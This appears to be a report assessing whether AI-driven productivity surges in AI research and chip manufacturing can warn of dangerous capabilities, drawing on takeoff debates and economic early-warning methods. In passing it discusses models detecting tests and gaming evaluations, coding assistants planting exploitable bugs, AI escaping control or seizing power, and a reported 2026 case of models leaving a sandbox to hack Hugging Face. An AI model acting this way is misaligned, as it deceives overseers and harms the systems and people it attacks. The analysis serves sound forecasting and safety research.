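# AI Progress in Research and Manufacturing as a Leading Indicator of Dual-Use Capabilities

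## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them, which was not the case a year earlier. One forecasting proposal treats this kind of change as a warning. If AI sharply raises productivity in the fields that produce AI, including AI research, chip design, chip manufacture and robotics, governments and developers should take the rise as a sign that AI systems with dangerous abilities are near. Such systems could, for example, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people or pursue long plans. Productivity in those fields would serve as a leading indicator, meaning a measure that changes before the event of interest, early and reliably enough to act on.

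Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, made a similar proposal in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She wants outsiders to monitor how widely AI is used, and how much it speeds up the work, across the whole "AI stack": software, chip design, chip manufacture, and the making of the machines that make chips. This is partly because a company with an AI agent good enough at AI research could move much faster in private, and then "other capabilities and therefore other risks might come online much faster" than people expect. The proposal covered in this report depends on the same assumption that faster AI research would bring other capabilities and risks sooner.

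Specialists disagree about what the use of AI in AI research means. According to a report on a July 2025 workshop by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see it as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. If the second group is right, productivity gains in AI research, like those from a better compiler, would indicate little about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

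### A concrete case

Suppose a leading laboratory has been improving its methods so that the computing power it needs to train a model of a given quality halves every twelve months. The halving time then drops to six months, and the laboratory credits its own AI systems with the speedup. An official in a national cybersecurity agency hears about this. She knows of no model that can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish on its own, and she has to decide whether to expect one within the year.

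The figures come from Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, which proposes a danger threshold at AI that triples a laboratory's pace of software progress (in the example, a halving every four months). The early warning is a doubling of the pace, or three years' worth of progress in eighteen months, with AI as a plausible cause. Forethought acknowledges that this warning fails if progress accelerates very suddenly, because there would be little time between the doubling and the tripling.

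The official's problem is harder than Forethought's, because she has to infer a skill in another field from a doubling in research. The two could be connected in two ways. The models that speed up research may be good at programming and at working unsupervised for hours, and hacking requires much the same skills, so the doubling could be a sign that the ability already exists. Or the faster research will produce the next, more capable model sooner. Amazon takes the second possibility seriously. It writes in its safety framework, quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), that automated AI research could speed up the development of models that pose severe risks, including in offensive cybersecurity.

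If she had estimated that an autonomous attacker was two years away, it could now arrive next month on the first route, while on the second her estimate should fall to between one and two years. Doubling the pace of software progress would cut the wait to one year if software were all that mattered, but better models also come from more chips, and the supply of chips has not doubled.

At least part of the proposal can now be checked against a real case, because AI models have already carried out a cyberattack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

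### Dual-use capabilities

A dual-use capability is an AI ability that is useful in ordinary work and can also cause serious harm. The standard example is finding flaws in software. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that this skill strengthens both defence and attack.

The usual starting list of dangerous capabilities comes from Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They name nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (the ability to escape and run copies of itself). They call the list non-exhaustive and deliberately leave out generically useful skills such as browsing the internet. Researchers still use the list. *Prioritization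 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, uses almost the same set but omits long-horizon planning.

Four of the nine capabilities matter most here. Shevlane and colleagues include under cyber-offence both discovering vulnerabilities in hardware, software or data and writing code to exploit them. They also include making good decisions inside a network after breaking in, while evading human defenders and automated detection. A model working as a coding assistant could plant subtle bugs to exploit later.

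Persuasion and manipulation covers shaping what people believe, even when the belief is false, through conversation or content such as social media posts. It also includes getting people to do things they would not otherwise do, including unethical acts. Teachers and salespeople use much of the same skill every day.

Long-horizon planning means making plans with many interdependent steps, usually over a long time, and adapting them when an obstacle or an adversary gets in the way. Shevlane and colleagues require the skill to carry over to unfamiliar settings without much trial and error, which is a fairly high standard. Planning seems harmless on its own, but any serious attack would probably require it.

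AI development covers building new AI systems from scratch, including dangerous ones, and adapting existing models to do better at tasks relevant to extreme risks. It also covers assistant models that could "significantly improve the productivity of actors building dual use AI capabilities", which is nearly the same as the signal that the proposal tells officials to watch. A surge in AI research productivity amounts to an observation of this capability, so a forecast that the surge will be followed by AI development can hardly fail and is uninformative when it succeeds. The proposal is worth testing on the other three capabilities, though planning has a similar problem because long research projects need it too.

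Having a skill is also not enough to do harm with it. CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, and these constraints differ a lot between fields. A model can write propaganda in bulk, but political influence also requires an audience and a platform. Cyberattacks face fewer such obstacles because whole operations happen online and developers train models heavily on code, where it is easy to check whether an answer works. A productivity signal that correctly predicted both skills could therefore predict damage from hacking well but damage from persuasion poorly.

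### The AI-relevant domains

The proposal focuses on fields whose output is used to make AI: AI research, chip design, chip manufacture, data-centre construction and robotics. One reason to watch them is that some adopt AI early. Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research before most other work. AI research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a large competitive edge. AI companies also have more data on their own workflows than on anyone else's.

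That reasoning fits AI research much better than it fits a chip factory or a building site. For those, the case rests on their output feeding back into AI. A laboratory can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements typically wait on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, as Chan and colleagues note. They also observe that this kind of feedback is old, since better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. The share of the work that AI takes over from people in each round may be new.

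Cotra would also monitor the heaviest users of AI in any industry. Her example is measuring how much faster or better a solar-panel factory makes panels once it has really adopted AI. The factory is outside the loop, but it might show what AI can do for manufacturing earlier than a chip plant would. Growth of the whole world economy is a much less precise measure. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues against Paul Christiano's use of it because the decisive dangers could come years before growth picks up.

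### Ability, use and output

"AI progress in research and manufacturing" can mean that AI models have become better at the work, that people use them for more of it, or that these fields produce more. News reports and companies use the phrase in all three senses without distinguishing them.

Anthropic's published figures, as Chan and colleagues report them, mostly measure how much the company uses AI. AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Neither number measures how much faster Anthropic makes discoveries. Capable AI systems can also fail to increase output. Mogensen and Stockton, in *Beyond benchmarks*, describe a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems,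 in which experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. A later METR trial suggested the opposite, but problems with its method limit confidence in the result.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a way to connect the three. In his model the effect of AI on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks that remain. A strict special case makes the point with simple arithmetic. Suppose that every task is necessary and that the tasks follow one another. Let $s$ be the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and $p$ the factor by which it does that part faster. Then

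$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/p}$$

If coding takes up 40% of researchers' time at a laboratory and AI writes 80% of the code ten times faster than a person, then $s$ is 0.32, $p$ is 10, and research goes about 1.4 times as fast. A laboratory that says AI writes "80% of our code" may therefore have gained 40%, or less if its researchers spend their days waiting for experiments to finish. Under the same assumptions, the official's doubling, if it is real, would require AI to have taken over at least half the work, even if the AI were infinitely fast.

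The proposal concerns productivity surges. A productivity surge is a rise in output per unit of input clearly above its earlier trend. A chip plant whose productivity grows by 10% every year is about 2.6 times as productive after ten years but has had no surge. It would have one if the rate rose from 10% to 20%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* looks for a similar change across the whole economy. One of the six signs it tracks, which the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021, is a rising rate of productivity growth. Measuring output per unit of input matters particularly for companies whose spending grows as fast as that of the AI laboratories, because a laboratory that doubles its discoveries by doubling its staff and chips is no more productive than before.

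### Why not test the models directly

Progress in research and manufacturing is an indirect signal of dual-use capabilities, and its appeal comes from the weaknesses of direct tests. A developer who worries about hacking, for example, can give a new model a hacking test. Shevlane and colleagues recommend running such tests at regular intervals during training, as well as on weaker models beforehand.

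Tests become less useful as models improve, because scores flatten near the maximum and researchers have to write harder ones. Cotra says that even a perfect score on all the benchmarks in use when she spoke would not have convinced her that a model threatened the world, which makes them a poor basis for an alarm. Models have also become harder to test reliably. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Such capabilities would probably be harder to miss in months of output from ordinary work.

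Scores can also stay secret, because companies usually publish them when they release a model, and a company far enough ahead could keep its best model for its own use. Cotra would have companies report their highest internal scores every three months, even if they have released nothing. But secrecy is a weak argument for preferring productivity data, because the same companies hold that data too and guard it more closely. As she notes, revealing the rate of discovery invites rivals to copy a laboratory if the rate is fast and embarrasses it in front of investors if the rate is slow.

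The most basic limitation of testing is that it can detect a capability only after some model has it, and may miss it even then. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warns that new capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and remain undetected for some time. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Extrapolating from smaller models helps, but some abilities appear only in larger ones.

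Productivity can have the same limitation, because AI can raise a laboratory's output only once a capable model exists and is in use there. A productivity surge gives earlier warning than a hacking test only if AI becomes good at research before it becomes good at hacking, or if the surge speeds up the arrival of the next model.

This indicator has an advantage over tests because sceptics might believe it. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change the world gradually over decades, asks people who call for costly precautions to name a continuous measure tied to the real world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra suggests productivity trials inside AI companies, together with evidence that the companies were rapidly giving their systems broad authority. Narayanan replies that this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his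 views. But Cotra told 80,000 Hours that observed productivity is "a very late but also very clear signal". A late signal may leave the official with no lead time, which is the time between when she can read the signal and when the capability exists.

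## What makes one measure a leading indicator of another

Whether the official gets any warning depends on timing, which economists who study recessions use to classify indicators. Leading indicators generally turn down before a recession begins and up before it ends. According to the reference article *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators*, coincident indicators turn at about the same time as the economy, and lagging indicators turn after a recession or recovery has started. The Conference Board, a nonprofit business membership organisation, publishes an index of each kind for the United States. Its leading index has ten components, including the length of the working week in factories. Employers often cut hours before jobs, so the working week can shrink while employment still looks healthy.

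A leading indicator has to lead something specific. The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* describes the leading index as a forecast of the coincident index, which summarises output, employment, sales and personal income. The official has no such target yet. She could date the arrival of an autonomous attacker from the first success in a laboratory test or from the first real break-in. Those dates could be many months apart, and a productivity surge might come before one and after the other.

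Anyone using a leading indicator also needs a rule for how large a change counts as a warning. The Conference Board's leading index turns around seven months before the economy, according to *Leading Economic Index November 2025*. Under the rule in *Leading Economic Index June 2026*, a recession is likely to be imminent or under way if the index has been falling at an annual rate of more than 4.3% for six months and about half or more of its components are weakening. The index last triggered that signal in September 2025, according to *Leading Economic Index March 2026*. Seven months later, *Leading Economic Index April 2026* still described a recession as unlikely, so the signal was probably a false alarm. A rule that treated every negative six-month growth rate as a warning would have done much worse. *Leading Economic Index July 2026* reported the first positive rate in over four years,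 so that rule would have kept its users on alert for most of that time.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, offered a way to measure how good such warnings are. They studied episodes in which a currency loses much of its value, or in which a central bank runs down its foreign reserves defending it. They followed 15 monthly measures, such as exports and share prices, in 20 countries. Each measure had a threshold, defined relative to the country's own history (the most extreme 10% of months, for example). If the measure crossed the threshold, they counted that as a signal that a crisis would follow within 24 months. Every month then falls into one of four cells:

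| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A (correct warning) | B (false alarm) |
| No signal | C (missed crisis) | D (correct silence) |

For each measure they chose the threshold that gave the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{B/(B+D)}{A/(A+C)}$$

The ratio divides the share of quiet months with a false alarm by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct warning. A measure that gives warnings at random has a ratio of about 1, and one that never gives a false alarm has a ratio of 0.

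Their best measure was the real exchange rate, which compares a country's prices with prices abroad. It had a ratio of 0.19, and a crisis followed 67% of its signals, according to the original results reprinted in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000). Exports had a ratio of 0.42, and a crisis followed 49% of their signals. Imports had a ratio of 1.16, which is slightly worse than guessing.

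A measure can have a low ratio and still miss many crises. The real exchange rate gave at least one signal before only 57% of them, and exports before 85%. A government that fears a missed crisis more than a false alarm might reasonably prefer exports. In a later paper, *An Early Warning System for Systemic Banking Crises*, O'Brien and Wosser judge their indicators partly by a "usefulness" measure that accounts for policymakers' preferences between these two errors.

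### What a signal does to the odds

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous new AI capability arrives after 20% of years. A productivity surge occurs in 70% of the years just before such an arrival and in 30% of the other years. Over 100 years, that makes 14 correct warnings, 24 false alarms, 6 missed events and 56 years of correct silence. The noise-to-signal ratio is 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, about the same as for exports. The probability that an arrival follows a surge is

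$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{signal}) = \frac{0.2\times 0.7}{0.2\times 0.7 + 0.8\times 0.3} \approx 0.37$$

A surge raises the official's estimate from 20% to about 37%, and a year without one lowers it to about 10%. This is useful information, even though 24 of the 38 alarms are false.

A shortcut for this calculation is to divide the odds before the signal by the noise-to-signal ratio, which gives the odds after it. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 (one to four), and dividing 0.25 by 0.43 gives 0.58, which corresponds to 37%. A rare event can remain unlikely even after a warning. If arrivals followed only 5% of years, the same surge would raise the probability to just 11%.

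Real warning systems can do worse than the example. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, tested how well the method would have worked just before the Asian financial crisis of 1997. They set the thresholds using data up to April 1995, combined the measures into a single estimated probability of crisis, and compared it with what happened next. They counted any estimate above 25% as an alarm. A crisis followed 37% of the alarms and 24% of the months without an alarm, so the alarms were less informative than the surge is in the example.

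Raising the alarm threshold to 50% made alarms more accurate, but the system then gave no warning in 96% of the months that came before a crisis. Only six of 460 country-months crossed the threshold, and a crisis followed five of them. Berg and Pattillo conclude that the forecasts were still better than random guesses.

### Too few events to learn from

Kaminsky and colleagues studied 72 crises, but AI models have crossed only a few capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act.

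Suppose a surge in research productivity came before each of three crossings. That record could be chance, since a signal that came on at random half the time would also precede all three crossings one time in eight. Chance successes are more likely when analysts search for indicators after the fact. Someone who tries ten unrelated random signals of this kind has about a 74% chance of finding at least one with a perfect record. Berg and Pattillo warn of this "spurious success" in the research on currency crises, which had far more events to draw on. Tuning the threshold has a similar effect. *Signaling Crises*, a paper on early-warning models, finds that optimising thresholds on past data makes a model fit those data too closely and perform worse on new cases.

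More frequent data would not fix this. One currency crisis can account for up to 24 pre-crisis months in the data, so hundreds of these months may come from only a few dozen crises. Similarly, monthly productivity figures would not add any threshold crossings.

AI also lacks the quiet periods that the method needs. Countries go through crises and recover, so the economists could count how often an indicator signaled a crisis and none followed. AI capabilities and the use of AI in research have both mostly kept rising, so almost any jump in one comes before some milestone in the other. This makes the false-alarm rate, the numerator of the ratio, nearly impossible to estimate.

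The list of past events can change as new data are added. Edison defined a crisis as a month in which pressure on the currency was far above its average for the whole sample. With data to April 1995, that rule identified five crises in Malaysia. With data to 1999, it identified only the one in 1997, because that collapse raised the threshold above the earlier episodes. Productivity surges have the same problem because they are also departures from a trend. If AI research speeds up enormously in 2027, an analyst who fits a trend through the whole period may no longer see a surge in 2026. The analyst can avoid this by using only the data available at the time.

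### Shared causes and direct causes

With so short a record, the official has to rely more on an explanation of why the signal should come first. A river gauge and a barometer both give early warning, but for different reasons. The water that passes an upstream gauge floods the town hours later, so engineers can prevent the flood by diverting that water. Low air pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and a storm, so holding the needle in place would remove the warning without preventing the storm.

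The two routes from the official's doubling to a hacking capability differ in the same way. If the doubling matters because it speeds up the next model, it is a cause of the danger, and a laboratory can delay the dangerous model by using less AI in its research. If it matters because research and hacking need similar skills, the doubling and the danger share a common cause. Keeping the model out of research would then remove the warning sign but leave the model's hacking ability intact, so the official would do better to test the model for hacking or strengthen the networks it might attack.

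The distinction also affects which surges she should worry about. Suppose the laboratory sped up because its engineers fixed a wasteful scheduling program in the data centre. If the indicator works through a common cause, this surge is irrelevant, because it reflects nothing about what the models can do. It still matters on the causal route, because the next model will arrive earlier regardless of why the laboratory sped up. Forethought's condition that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling is therefore essential for a common cause and much less important for the causal route.

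Acting on a signal can also make it less reliable. Berg and Pattillo point out that governments may respond to a warning and avert the crisis, so that an early warning system stops working once it is published. In the four-cell table, each averted crisis looks like a false alarm. They also describe the opposite danger, that traders may focus on one variable and react in a way that sets off a crisis that might not otherwise have happened. Publishing evidence of a surge in AI research could have a similar effect if it persuaded rival laboratories to invest more.

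### How much warning a common cause gives

For the common-cause case, a simple model gives the lead time. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Suppose that the time horizon doubles every $T$ months, so that after $t$ months it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/T}$$

Let $h_P$ be the horizon that models need for the productive work and $h_D$ the longer horizon they need for the dangerous act. Getting from the first to the second takes $\log_2(h_D/h_P)$ doublings of $T$ months each. The official cannot read the signal as soon as models reach $h_P$, however. It takes $a$ months for laboratories to adopt the models and for output to rise (the adoption lag), and another $m$ months for someone to measure and report the rise. Subtracting both delays gives

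$$\text{lead} = T\log_2\!\left(\frac{h_D}{h_P}\right) - (a+m)$$

In this example, useful research work requires a horizon of 1 hour and a dangerous cyberattack requires one of 20 hours, about what a skilled person would need for one simulated attack on a company network. Adoption takes 12 months and reporting takes 3. The models' horizon must double about 4.3 times to grow from 1 hour to 20. The inputs are illustrative, but the three doubling times below fall within the range of published estimates for AI models.

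| Doubling time (months) | From useful to dangerous (months) | Adoption and reporting (months) | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30.3 | 15 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 15 | 2.3 |
| 2.9 | 12.5 | 15 | −2.5 |

If the doubling time is seven months, the official has more than a year to prepare. If it is 2.9 months, she reads about the surge more than two months after the dangerous capability exists. Faster progress shortens the warning because it reduces the time between the two abilities, while the delays in organisations stay the same. In this example, the warning disappears at a doubling time of about three and a half months. Cutting the reporting delay from three months to one adds two months of warning, however fast progress is.

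The result is also very sensitive to $h_P$. If laboratories see no real gain until models can handle four-hour tasks, the lead at a seven-month doubling time falls from 15 months to about one month. This could easily happen if employers insist on a high success rate while an attacker can tolerate repeated failures.

The formula assumes that the surge itself does not change the speed of progress. Suppose instead that both routes operate, and the doubling time drops from 7 months to 3.5 when the surge begins, 12 months after models reach the one-hour mark. By then the horizon is about 3.3 hours, and the remaining 2.6 doublings take about 9 months. The official waits 3 months for the report, which leaves her about 6 months, rather than the 15 she would have expected using the old doubling time.

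### Choosing indicators by mapping what depends on what

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to choose warning signs for AI without a long record of past events. Researchers first ask experts which milestones lie on the way to an event of concern. The paper recommends asking them about problems they know first-hand, such as the limitations of the methods they use every day, and turning those limitations into milestones. The experts then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. The "canaries" are milestones that have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks on the way to something important.

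One of their examples is voter manipulation. The researchers would interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. They might say that targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Specialists in language and machine learning would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing, and the best-connected advances would become canaries.

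Cremer and Whittlestone's other illustration concerns AI that matches an average adult on economically relevant tasks. They started by interviewing 25 experts in several disciplines, but drew the graph themselves and call it far from definitive. The graph yielded three candidates: representations that separate the distinct elements of an input, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that are not directly visible, such as intentions. These are harder to monitor than exports or share prices, because two observers could easily disagree about whether a model has flexible memory, let alone about the month it was acquired.

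Cremer and Whittlestone would rather monitor some canaries that turn out to be false alarms than miss an important one, so they suggest a low bar for inclusion. They also acknowledge that a good map of milestones could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

Automated AI research would probably qualify as a canary on such a graph, since it could lead to progress on almost everything else. But the arrows represent only direct causes. If research productivity and hacking skill both come from the same general ability, the graph has an arrow from that ability to each of them and none between the two, and the method would select the general ability instead. Canaries in coal mines were indicators because of a common cause, since the gas harmed both the birds and the miners but affected the birds first.

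Both kinds of indicator need a delay between the signal and the event. Cremer and Whittlestone assume that milestones will be some time apart, but they concede that a canary capability could lead to very rapid progress on the next milestones. They leave adding timescales to the graphs for future work.

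## The argument that useful AI arrives visibly before dangerous AI

So far the official has had to take the delay between signal and danger on trust. The usual reason to expect one is an argument with three premises:

- *Continuity*: weaker but useful AI systems come before very powerful ones.
- *Shared skills*: largely the same abilities make a system useful and make it dangerous.
- *Visibility*: people put useful applications to work, where others can see them, before the dangerous uses appear.

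If all three premises hold, an AI system that is almost good enough to hack into a bank will already be widely known to be good at programming. Continuity implies that there will be intermediate systems, and the other two premises imply that these systems will be relevant to danger and will appear early enough for people to notice.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

The claims that AI progress will be continuous and visible come mostly from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defended them in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, though Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he sees about a one-in-three chance of a fast one.

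He reasons that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a great deal. Investors would also have strong reasons to build it. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained one that transformed the economy, and made enormous profits for those six months.

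Christiano made this argument testable by predicting that world output will complete a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. At 3% annual growth, close to the recent rate, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, which would be hard to miss. If growth were even over those four years, an observer who recognised it after the first year would have at least three more years before the one-year doubling began.

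The history of technology gives some support to the view that progress is gradual. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. It describes large jumps as extremely rare across all technologies and finds no convincing argument that AI will be different, although it treats the question as open. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule.

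Christiano thinks the best argument against his view is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, but only humans build power stations. If early general AI resembled the chimpanzee, it would be of little use until a small improvement made it enormously powerful. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or running an economy, so a small change could greatly increase those abilities as a side effect. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so he expects it to rise more smoothly.

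Continuous progress implies that AI will be a mediocre hacker before it is an excellent one, and likewise for research, but AI could still become a good hacker before it becomes a good researcher. The official can infer that good research comes first only if hacking and research draw on the same skills and the dangerous act requires more of the shared ability than the useful work does, as assumed in the time-horizon example.

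### Yudkowsky's objections to continuity and visibility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, answered the essay in a written exchange with Christiano in 2021. He grants that any powerful AI will have predecessors containing most of its technology, but denies that they must have a comparable share of its effects. He points out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier.

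He also uses the example of a nuclear pile. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, and the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction is 1. A pile with a factor of 0.999 is almost the same machine as one with a factor of 1.001. Without an outside source of neutrons, after 10,000 generations the first has about 1/22,000 of the neutrons it started with, while the second has about 22,000 times as many. If AI that improves AI works like this, it could be unimpressive until shortly before it crosses a similar threshold.

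Christiano responds that big jumps mostly happen where few people were trying. Performance can leap when a large laboratory takes up a problem that lone programmers had worked on, as DeepMind did with the board game Go. He expects that by the time AI is close to transforming the world, companies will have invested so much that they will already have made the easy gains. Yudkowsky doubts that they will invest in the right approach. He thinks the decisive prototype could come from an unusual area of the field that almost nobody had funded, much as the Wright brothers worked outside the main transport industry.

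Coding assistants provide a partial test of this disagreement. Christiano predicted a series of gradually improving assistants, poor at first, that would significantly speed up programming well before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Programmers did get a long series of improving assistants, and by May 2026 AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. This favours Christiano, mainly because his prediction was more specific. It can't settle what happens at higher levels of ability, which neither has observed.

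Growing revenue from AI is similar evidence. Suppose a believer in continuity expects catastrophically dangerous AI only after annual AI revenue passes $10 trillion, while a sceptic thinks it equally likely to arrive at any order of magnitude between $10 million and $10 trillion. If revenue reaches $100 billion without a catastrophe, the world has passed through four of the sceptic's six orders of magnitude. The sceptic gave this a one-in-three chance, so the odds should shift towards continuity by a factor of three. But a sceptic who thinks dangerous AI will need a new method can reject this calculation, because they have no reason to connect its arrival with the revenue of present methods.

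Yudkowsky's other main objection is that useful AI may not visibly speed up the economy before dangerous AI arrives. He thinks regulation and bureaucracy hold back most of the economy, and that moderately clever AI can't remove them. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and nearly all the remaining time goes on getting permission to sell it. In one of his examples, the company that builds the world-ending AI could also have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved it. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend until the end. Christiano replies that factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips leave plenty of room for growth, and that at least some countries would allow it.

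### Two effects with different delays

Kokotajlo reaches a similar conclusion about growth without assuming a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their power to reduce the risk from AI. Both this point and faster growth would result from AI's abilities, and each would follow its own set of abilities after its own delay. Anyone who claims that growth will come first therefore has to make a case about both when AI will gain each set of abilities and how long each delay will last.

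Let $c_U$ be the date when AI has the abilities needed to speed up growth, and $d_U$ the time it then takes to do so. Let $c_D$ and $d_D$ be the same quantities for the dangerous outcome. Faster growth gives a warning only if

$$c_U + d_U < c_D + d_D$$

Suppose AI able to speed up growth exists at the start of 2028 but takes six years to spread, so the economy accelerates in 2034. AI able to seize power exists at the start of 2031 and needs one year, so it succeeds in 2032. The useful abilities arrive three years before the dangerous ones, as continuity would suggest, but the economy accelerates two years after AI seizes power. This objection to visibility works even if the other two premises are true.

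Christiano's answer, which Kokotajlo relayed in a later comment on his own essay, is that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products. Companies can therefore deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before substantially better versions exist. In the example, cutting the six-year delay to one year would bring faster growth forward to 2029, three years before the disaster. The answer is strong for software, which a company can update overnight, but much weaker where the delay comes from building factories, obtaining licences or overcoming resistance from people whose jobs are at stake, because faster product design removes none of those obstacles. Kokotajlo found the point helpful but did not significantly change his mind.

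The disagreement is easier to state with two terms from Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Capability takeoff is how fast AI's abilities improve, and impact takeoff is how fast its effects grow in some field. Davidson measures capability takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them. Because this measures what AI could do, a model might qualify even if hardly anyone uses it.

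Davidson's rough guess is that capability takeoff will take about three years. If AI remains under human control, he expects its use to take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to over 95%. Adoption would be slower because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, workers and organisations will resist replacement, and people will be cautious about giving AI important decisions. If AI escapes human control, he expects its impact to grow faster than its capability, since the systems would no longer need human permission. Useful applications would then lag far behind capability while dangerous ones followed quickly, which is the combination that worries Kokotajlo.

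AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* also separates ability from effect, but reaches the calmer conclusion that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world and that even a long-term economic transformation is uncertain. If harmful uses are delayed as long as useful ones, useful AI would still arrive visibly before dangerous AI. But harmful uses probably face shorter delays in some fields, because a criminal who breaks into a computer network doesn't need a licence or a retrained workforce.

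Davidson's estimates also show that continuous progress can still leave little time. His best guess is that going from 20% of tasks to all of them requires 10,000 times as much effective computing power, which counts both more chips and better algorithms. He thinks effective computing power will probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow a hundredfold. The step would take nearly six years at the lower rate and two at the higher. A comparison with chimpanzee brains suggests that the step might need only ten times as much, which would take between six months and a year and a half at the same rates.

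A very short takeoff would also make the intermediate systems less useful. Companies normally have to reorganise work before they can automate a fifth of somebody's job, and Davidson notes that this tends to take decades. If complete automation follows within a few years, many companies may never finish reorganising. Weaker AI would then still exist before stronger AI, as continuity requires, but its effects would barely show in the statistics.

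### Kokotajlo's fork

Kokotajlo sketches a broader argument with two cases. If the strategically important AI skills arrive together, AI could go quickly from being unable to do anything important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply. Economic growth would then speed up too late to be a warning. If the skills arrive separately, the ones that speed up the economy could come before or after the ones that cause disaster.

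Separate arrival contradicts the premise that the skills are shared. Joint arrival is compatible with that premise, and causes trouble only if the middle stage, in which AI does everything badly and expensively, is short. Kokotajlo reasonably says that joint arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely, but it doesn't make one certain. If the middle stage lasted five years, the official would see clumsy AI researchers and clumsy AI hackers at about the same time, and would have time to prepare for better versions of both. The fork therefore doesn't prove that no indicator can work, but it does show that shared skills help her only if progress is slow enough.

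Defenders of growth statistics also reply that there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some useful effect should come first. Kokotajlo answers that a few useful applications would not change world growth. To do that, AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human work, which he supposes for the sake of argument is 30% of tasks. By then, he thinks, it might well have automated enough to make at least one kind of disaster possible.

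Davidson puts that danger much later. He expects AI to be capable of over 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably over 85%, before it can disempower humanity. To add $3 trillion a year to the world economy, it would need to be capable of only about 6%. He still gives about a 15% chance that AI's economic impact will be below $3 trillion when a system that can disempower humanity exists, mainly because progress could be fast and deployment slow. He calls this figure especially uncertain. It also applies only to disempowering humanity, which requires far more capability than a serious cyberattack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, world output had come nowhere near doubling in four years, so Christiano's test could be met and still give no warning of dangers at that level.

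### Expensive AI and hoarded AI

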